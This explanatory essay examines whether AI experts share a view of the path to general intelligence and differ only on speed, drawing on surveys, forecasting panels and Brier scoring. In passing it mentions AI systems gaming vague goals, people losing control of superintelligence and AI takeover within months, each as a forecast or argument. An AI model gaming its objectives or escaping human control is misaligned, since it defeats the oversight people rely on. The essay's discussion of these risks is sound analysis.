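# Do AI experts agree on the path and disagree only on speed?

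## The claim, and what would count as agreeing on the path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Companies such as OpenAI are trying to build it, and researchers have argued for decades about whether and when anyone will succeed. Many also discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Some people expect AGI within a year or two, some expect it around the middle of the century, and some doubt that current research leads to it.

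One common explanation for this spread is that experts share a picture of where AI is going and differ only about how soon it gets there. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives a popular version in an explainer on AGI forecasts. It says most experts agree that AGI is possible and will have transformative consequences, but still debate when it will arrive. BlueDot concedes that experts agree less about what the consequences will be, since some expect radical abundance and others human extinction. This is a large concession, because two people who both expect AGI in 2030 can still disagree about whether it will go well or kill everyone.

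The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes the strongest recent version of the claim in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a "superintelligence perspective", on which AI systems will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years. This sets off recursive self-improvement, in which each better AI helps to build the next. Superintelligence follows quickly and transforms the world very soon after it arrives, whereas electricity and the internet took decades. Williams leans towards the sceptics, but he thinks their arguments show at most that the perspective is "wrong about speed and scale", meaning that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual. He says the strongest sceptical arguments do not dispute that the believers are "directionally correct".

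Disagreement about scale is already about more than speed, because a weaker superintelligence is a different outcome from a stronger one, and waiting longer does not turn one into the other. Williams's list of views also leaves out alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People can accept everything on the list and still disagree about whether humanity survives. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, is judging the outcome rather than its timing when he calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

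Williams also selects which sceptics to count. He includes Pinker as a "responsible" one, but excludes people who dismiss today's systems as fancy auto-complete or confidently predict that deep learning, the method behind them, is about to stop making progress. This removes many of those who would deny the direction outright, though some of the sceptics he keeps still deny a good part of it. One of them, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, wrote out a chain in September 2026 that runs from delegating tasks to AI, through automating tasks, automating whole processes and making faster progress, to recursive self-improvement and finally an intelligence explosion (self-improvement that keeps accelerating and yields a very large gain in capability in a short time). He put a "not equal" sign between each step and the next, disputing whether one brings about the other. He cites software as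 a precedent, because AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet output has risen only moderately and the companies still need engineers.

### A disagreement about speed alone

Speed, or timing, means when AI reaches a given milestone. The path is everything else about the future of AI: which events happen, what causes them, what order they come in and what results. Two experts disagree only on speed if they expect the same events in the same order, give each event the same probability once the one before it has happened, and differ on the dates. In symbols, with events E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, experts A and B must have P_A(Eₖ₊₁ | Eₖ) = P_B(Eₖ₊₁ | Eₖ) at every step.

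Three invented experts show what this requires.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of AGI | 2028 | 2045 | 2028 |
| Chance that AI research then speeds itself up strongly | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of superintelligence, given that speed-up | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that people lose control, given superintelligence | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of the whole chain | 6% | 6% | 5% |

A and B expect AGI 17 years apart but agree on everything that follows from it. C expects AGI in the same year as A but disagrees with A about almost everything else. C doubts that AI research will speed itself up, but is far more frightened of superintelligence if it comes. A and C would therefore look alike, and B different, in a survey that covered only the year of AGI. All three would give nearly the same answer if asked only for the overall chance of losing control, because C's lower chances for the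 first two steps happen to offset the higher chance for the last.

Real forecasts can also leave it unclear whether people agree on the order of events. *Where I stand on RSI*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), reproduces an AI-generated summary of predictions that three researchers made on a podcast. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave about two years until AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive, and three to four years until it surpasses top experts at all computer-based work. Charlie O'Neill gave five to ten years for both. Schulman therefore expects the boost to research to come first, but O'Neill's answers do not commit him to that order.

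The forecasts also have to be about the same milestone. Surveys distinguish high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when machines can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, from full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although the two sound similar, their median forecasts in one large survey are 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages that people often run together: when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

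### Five questions about the path

The path divides into five questions on which experts can differ even when they agree on a date for AGI.

1. Do current methods suffice? Scaling means improving AI by using more computing power and data with broadly the same methods. Some researchers think that scaling, with modest refinements, leads to AGI. Others think current systems lack something essential, such as an internal model of how the world works.
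2. Does automated AI research speed itself up? Each improvement may bring the next one sooner, or shortages of computing power, data and good judgement may absorb the gains. The most disputed possibility is a software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion that comes from better software on a roughly fixed stock of computing power.
3. What shape does takeoff have? Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It could pass through many visible steps that each change the world before the next, or happen abruptly inside one laboratory.
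4. How does diffusion go? Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms and institutions. Very capable AI might clear away the obstacles to its own adoption. Regulation, liability and the slowness of organisations might instead hold it to the pace of earlier technologies.
5. How hard is alignment? It may yield to ordinary engineering and correction over time, or developers may get only one chance at it and fail.

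Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind on a larger question. Their capability and diffusion cruxes correspond to the questions about current methods and diffusion. Their takeoff crux covers both self-improvement and the shape of takeoff, which are worth keeping apart because someone can expect AI research to accelerate dramatically and still expect a continuous rise with plenty of warning. Someone else may expect bottlenecks to prevent the acceleration.

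Whether takeoff is a matter of speed or of path also depends on how one defines it. Sarma and colleagues report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it in clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with decades or more counting as slow and minutes to days as fast. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one year. His definition concerns the path because it depends on which doubling comes first.

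Alignment is missing from the RAND cruxes, probably because Sarma and colleagues look for questions whose answers shift the expected date of AGI. Someone who loses hope in alignment has little reason to change that date. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, comes closer to addressing alignment. She asks how far the current paradigm can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future AI will remain a tool or become something else. The last question bears on alignment because a system with aims of its own is harder to keep to its users' intentions than a tool is. None of her three questions is about diffusion.

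Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three archetypes. Scaling maximalists think current methods are enough and expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s; Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the paper's main example. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs new ideas. The more hopeful among them expect AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and the rest expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but still expect the economy to change only in the 2040s or later. The archetypes give different dates because they hold different beliefs about causes.

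However, experts who disagree about the path do not always disagree much about dates. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the RAND report's leading example of a paradigm shift advocate, argues that systems which generate text one token at a time cannot reach human-level intelligence. Yet in 2024 he thought such intelligence might take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He is much closer to Amodei on timing than on method.

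According to Sarma and colleagues, even researchers who share a background, an employer and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. If so, more information alone will not bring them to agree. The RAND team drew this judgement from existing literature and collected no new data. Language models drafted most of the text, which the team then checked and revised.

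### Where speed and path run together

The RAND archetypes also show how easily a disagreement about the path can be recorded as one about dates. Sarma and colleagues' summary table gives a timeline of "2050s or later" for the view that deep learning has fundamental limits and that AGI needs a new paradigm. That is reasonable as a forecast. But if "never by this route" always counts as "much later", then every sceptic will count as disagreeing only about speed, and no evidence could show otherwise.

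A fairer test is to ask sceptics whether AGI would arrive if developers kept using current methods for another fifty years, with as much computing power and data as they liked. Sceptics who say yes disagree about speed, while those who say no disagree about the path, whatever year they would give in a survey.

The same test works for self-improvement, where "slower" can mean two things. The feedback loop may accelerate as the believers expect, but with each round taking longer than they expect, or each round may bring a smaller gain than the one before. If every round gives half the gain of the previous one, the total never exceeds twice the first gain, however long the loop runs.

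Lambert's view shows how the word "directionally" can hide a disagreement about causes. He quotes the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who expects people predicting an intelligence explosion within a few years to prove "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". Ngo expects no superintelligence for at least eight years, but progress so fast that it will feel as if they had been right. Lambert says this is close to his own view, but his reasons for doubting an explosion are about causes. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up progress massively, that adding more AI agents in parallel brings diminishing returns, and that resources and politics set limits AI can do little about. He sees self-improvement mostly as a way to sustain progress as costs rise exponentially, and more time would not turn that into an explosion.

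People who object to early dates often doubt the mechanism behind them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. One critic, Cindy Wu, replies that most of the work of making AGI lies in turning vague goals into measures that an AI can pursue without gaming them. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They disagree about whether recursive self-improvement works, and the date depends on who is right.

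Speed can also change the path. Expert B in the table expects 17 more years of safety research before AGI than Expert A does, yet both put the chance of losing control at 10%. This makes sense only if they think the extra years achieve nothing, or that something else cancels the benefit. Many people believe the years matter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that he calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. A pause is worth having only if time improves the odds. Extra years would also let governments, employers and schools adapt to weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

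When two experts expect AGI at different dates and also expect different outcomes, we have to ask each of them to assume the other's date. Suppose B expects AGI in 2045 and A expects it sooner. If A would adopt all of B's probabilities after assuming the 2045 date, their different expectations came entirely from speed. Any difference that remains is about the path.

### Who counts as an expert

The amount of agreement depends on which experts one asks. BlueDot's explainer referred to "most experts". When the website Clearer Thinking reprinted it under its author's name, Hastings-Woodhouse, as *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, the phrase became "most experts in the relevant tech industries". That is a much narrower group, with money and careers in the technology.

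People who build or study AI systems know most about the methods, while economists and other social scientists know more about diffusion. Superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, are skilled at prediction. All have some claim to expertise on a question this broad, but their records differ. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it badly and AI experts less so, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Williams cites a 2022 forecast in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. These results are good reasons to trust insiders more on how fast capabilities will grow in the short run,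 but weaker reasons to trust them more on diffusion or alignment, where nobody has a comparable record.

Public debates draw on an even smaller pool. Many of the best-known ones are between people who read the same blogs and work in or near the same few companies. The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an intelligence explosion. Lambert thinks the city's competitive AI scene amplifies any concern about AI, and Ngo complains of "bandwagoning". Worry about the outcome extends well beyond this circle. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than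 half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But people can share that worry without accepting the circle's account of how the danger would arise.

When two members of the circle agree on the path, they may only be repeating an assumption that everyone around them shares but that economists or sceptical academics might dispute. Their disagreements deserve more weight, because people who share a vocabulary are less likely to misunderstand each other. Better evidence would come from an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which people who disagree try to find out why, particularly if the two sides come from different professions.

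## What large expert surveys say about when

The largest survey of AI researchers reaches well beyond the leading companies. In October 2023, a team led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked thousands of published researchers when AI would reach various milestones and what would follow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. The survey was the third in a series, after those in 2016 and 2022. A journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) includes more comparisons to the 2016 results.

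### How the 2023 survey worked

The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 in one of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and a journal), and found email addresses for 92% of them. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be more likely to reply. In a small trial, offering $50 raised the response rate, so the team offered it to everyone. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of those people responded.

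Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. 
In total, 1,714 people estimated when machines could do every task (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), and 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation (full automation of labor, or FAOL). Both definitions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

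Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave its probability within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, which gives a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%. They then averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to the milestone arriving by year t, the combined forecast for n respondents is

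F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

| Year of a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 75 | 104 | 69 |

The 2023 forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037.

The year 2047, usually called the median forecast, is when the average of respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, so it is a poor measure of how far individuals agree. The average would be 50% in 2047 if every respondent gave HLMI an even chance by that year, or if half gave 95% and half gave 5%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement. Taking the median of each respondent's own 50% year, for example, might give a different date.

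The method also turns some doubts about the path into dates. A few respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked for a year, and the team entered these answers as 100 million years. A researcher who thinks AI will never do everything people do therefore counts as someone who expects it extremely late. The team had to handle such answers somehow to produce an average curve, and the exact number made no difference to the results.

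### Nearly the same endpoint, 69 years apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation. A consistent forecaster would therefore expect full automation of labor (FAOL) no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents put FAOL 69 years later. The gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes it.

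They suggest several possible causes. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name an occupation that would be among the last to go. The most common category they named was their own, computer and mathematical work. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or have pictured employers replacing staff, although the question told them to ignore adoption. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues makes this last mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

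The team assigned questions at random, so the people who answered about tasks should hold much the same views as those who answered about occupations. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from the questions. Some of it may still reflect a real belief, for instance that machines will master separate tasks long before anyone can combine them into a whole job. That would be a belief about the path, but we can't tell from the survey whether people held it or misread the question.

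Forecasts also depend on the format of the answers. Grace and colleagues found that people who named years for fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same chance at 34 years. This 17-year difference is as large as the one between the invented experts A and B, who expected AGI in 2028 and 2045. Two real experts who give dates that far apart in different interviews may have answered different questions.

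As a rough check, the team also asked respondents what fraction of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area of AI had made since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 years to human level. This is close to the combined forecast of 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL, so HLMI is probably the better guide to what researchers expect of the technology.

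### Steady near-term forecasts and a wide spread of opinion

The long-range dates also moved far more than the short-range ones. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, while forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Compared with 2016, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts for 15 of the 18 comparable tasks had moved later, even though the HLMI date had moved earlier. A change in the HLMI date therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have changed their minds about the steps leading to it.

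Individual forecasts of HLMI varied widely in both 2022 and 2023. The confidence band around the average curve narrowed in 2023 only because the sample was larger. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, 44% said not much, 46% a moderate amount and only 10% a lot. Many researchers seem to think their expectations are more typical than they are, which may help explain why the idea that experts share a picture is so popular.

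### What researchers expect after human-level AI

For some survey questions, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists and estimate how likely different outcomes are after that. These conditional probabilities are needed to separate views about the path from views about speed.

One question presented this argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Other questions asked for probabilities at set intervals after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

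| Median probability in 2023 | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |

The typical respondent thus expects a dramatic acceleration eventually but not immediately. Since the first survey, the HLMI date has moved 14 years closer, while the other medians have stayed the same except for the 60%, which was 50% in 2016. This is good evidence for half of the popular claim, because researchers as a group changed their view of speed without changing their view of what follows. But it is weak evidence that they agree with each other about what follows, because the median can be 50% even when many answers are near 0% and many are near 100%.

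Opinions about outcomes varied widely. 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, but 38% of respondents put it at 10% or more, and one in ten put it at 25% or more. Many respondents were themselves uncertain. Of those who leaned optimistic, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of those who leaned pessimistic gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

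Wording affects these answers as well. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and its median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of this happening because people could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. A difference of a few percentage points between two experts' estimates therefore means little, although the difference between 1% and 25% is probably real.

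An older survey lets us directly compare disagreement about dates with disagreement about what comes next. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Their definition of HLMI was easier to meet, requiring only a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

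| | AGI conference participants | Most cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72 of 111 | 29 of 100 |
| Median year of a 50% chance of HLMI | 2040 | 2050 |
| Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | 90% | 50% |
| Mean chance of an existential catastrophe | 24% | 8% |

The two groups' predicted dates for HLMI were only ten years apart, but they disagreed widely about what it would lead to. The samples are small, and the conference participants had chosen to attend events about AGI. Still, a survey that asked only for dates would have made the groups look almost alike.

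### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and test predictions, started it in 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Unlike a one-off survey of published AI researchers, LEAP includes economists and can track how the same people change their minds. The experts in the second wave, in August and September 2025, were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. That wave also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

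*Introducing LEAP*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), describes three scenarios for the end of 2030 that a panel of experts considered. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but falls well short of transforming society. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. FRI first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. However, the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of events. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected colleagues to disagree might still have answered 25% for rapid. FRI corrected its report after critics pointed this out. The figures are better read as a forecast that the experts will still disagree in 2030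 about how fast AI has progressed.

Experts and superforecasters usually give similar medians. The table shows three examples from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and its eighth wave, which the panel answered in April and May 2026. FRI describes the eighth wave in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that come from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
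| Longest software task, in hours of human work, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Year in which AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

Drug discovery is one of the few subjects on which superforecasters expect considerably more of AI than the experts do.

Experts differ much more from one another than they do, as a group, from superforecasters. Asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI in 2030, the median expert said about 30%. A quarter of experts said 15% or less, and another quarter said 50% or more. The lowest tenth expected under 10%, and the highest tenth over 70%. Whether someone is an expert or a superforecaster therefore helps little in predicting their forecast.

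Some of this disagreement is about what AI does once it is capable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. An expert's overall forecast of economic growth is the average of the growth they expect under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, weighted by the probability they give each case. Forecasts can therefore differ because experts disagree about the probabilities, which concern the pace of AI, or about the growth in each case, which concerns its effects. Using a variance decomposition to separate these sources, Karger and colleagues found that economic forecasts differed mainly because experts held different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, which is a disagreement about the path, and less because they expected different rates of progress.

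Later waves of LEAP have covered robotics, security and the economy. FRI chose the fourth wave's questions to get forecasts about a possible explosion in capabilities caused by AI-driven research, as it explains in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The fifth wave, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on an FRI benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, objected to FRI's summary of their answers, arguing in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "bullish" is the wrong word for them and that the full report is more nuanced than the blog post.

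The eighth wave asked about AGI directly. FRI defined it as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

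FRI's approach has the advantage of asking separately whether AGI will arrive and when, so sceptics don't have to invent a date. The answers also suggest that experts think AGI becomes more likely than not somewhat later than 2050. Multiplying the median answers to the two questions gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%). The chance reaches 50% between those years, in the late 2050s.

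This is later than the 2047 that AI authors gave for HLMI, which is surprising because AGI in FRI's sense excludes physical work and may cost more than people do. The panelists had also seen another two and a half years of rapid progress. The economists and policy researchers on the panel may be more cautious than AI authors, or panelists may expect their colleagues to be slow to agree that AGI has arrived. The difference is not good evidence that experts have moved their dates back.

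### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematics questions, each with a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians had solved only one in the 25 years since the prizes began. In the second wave of LEAP, experts estimated how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The median estimates were 10%, 20% and 60%.

For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% and another quarter gave 30% or less. The highest tenth gave 95% and the lowest tenth 10%. According to LEAP, computer scientists, economists, other experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers, so profession does not explain the spread.

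In September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics.

The Brier score is a standard way to score such forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

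| Forecast for 2040 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth of experts | 10% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 30% | 0.49 |
| Median | 60% | 0.16 |
| Highest quarter | 81% | 0.04 |
| Highest tenth | 95% | 0.003 |

For the lowest and highest groups, the table uses the probability at the edge of the group. The median expert does reasonably well on the 2040 question but worse on 2030 (0.64) and 2027 (0.81). One result cannot show that the optimists are better forecasters in general, since events with a 30% chance should still happen three times in ten. But the typical expert expected this to take much longer.

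The panelists' written explanations give two different reasons for low forecasts. Some panelists doubted that AI would succeed in time, citing the slow historical rate of solutions or the prize rules, which require at least two years of checking after publication. Others doubted the path itself, because they thought that current systems could only apply known techniques and that a solution would need creativity or an entirely new design. A 30% forecast for 2040 doesn't distinguish between these doubts. The result is strong evidence against the second group's view of mathematics. Whether it also counts against their view of AI in general depends on how similar other work is to mathematics, where proofs are unusually easy to check.

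Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company, working with mathematicians, might solve one of the problems in another twelve to eighteen months. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Sceptics mostly ignored or dismissed such company announcements. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. The company's optimism proved more accurate, although a rival solved the problem first, slightly later than predicted.

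The AI authors had been further off. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind by about 2050. Todd reports that in the next survey of the series, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median of about 2054. Seventeen forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus did better on a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required the AI to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. They gave a median of December 2035 and a chance of about one in four before 2030.

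### How expectations changed in 2026

By May 2026 experts thought AI would matter somewhat more than they had thought the previous summer. FRI measures this on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, while electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts who took part in both the first and eighth waves raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. In the eighth wave, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. These levels describe how much AI changes society by a fixed date, so two experts who give different answers could again be disagreeing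 about speed or about path.

The panelists answered before the autumn's mathematical results. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. Those who moved their dates for this reason have become more confident that AI research speeds itself up, which is one of the five questions about the path, and their new dates follow from that. But reporters look for people who have changed their minds, and such stories cannot show how many others have not.

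Todd, a LEAP panelist, checked his predictions in October. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He attributes part of his error to hedging in early 2025, when he forecast roughly midway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one that began that year. The faster trend continued. That mistake was about speed, but he had also expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers and its ability to have new ideas.

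Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance may have changed too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, only 35% said somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure any change.

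### How far to trust the forecasts

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, so its results would mislead if the people who replied thought differently from those who did not. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and that people from the four newly added outlets gave answers similar to the rest. These comparisons cannot rule out that, within each group, people already interested in the future of AI were more likely to finish the survey. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), people who responded to a 2019 survey had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite the work, than those who did not, and more of them worked in universities. If the same happened in 2023, the survey underrepresents the researchers in industry who see new systems first. Those researchers may expect faster progress,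 but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' products.

FRI chose LEAP's panelists for their expertise, so they are not a random sample of any profession. The mix of computer scientists, economists and policy researchers affects every median.

Even a perfect sample would show only what experts believe. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey in the series, acknowledged that political experts had predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It suggested that AI researchers might do better because progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular and because averaging many people's guesses cancels some of their errors. Averaging does not help when most people err in the same direction, as they did about mathematics. Expertise may not help much either. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion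 Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

Forecasters have been too cautious about AI companies' revenue, but not about AI's effects on the wider economy so far. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Anyone who moves every forecast date earlier because AI solved hard mathematics early is assuming that the economy will follow AI capability after a fixed delay, and experts disagree about that.

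## Whether current methods can reach general intelligence

A forecast date reveals little about how a researcher expects AGI to be achieved. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about the method rather than the date. About three quarters of those who answered thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This seems to contradict the idea that experts agree on the path, but how strongly depends on who answered and what they took "current approaches" to mean.

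### What the AAAI survey asked

The survey accompanied a report by a panel of 24 senior researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people responded. Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so the results mostly reflect academic opinion. More than half of the respondents were in North America, and about a fifth were students.

Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* gave the figure as 76%, combining the answers "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Live Science described the question as about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the question's actual wording is broader. Someone can doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI and still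 expect it from other current methods, such as neural networks that learn from video or by trial and error.

Respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered questions on reasoning, 36% on public perceptions of AI, and 31% on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the report led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, warns of bias from this self-selection. Of those who answered the questions on perceptions, 79% thought perceptions of AI's capabilities did not match reality. Researchers tired of hype may have been especially keen to answer the AGI questions too.

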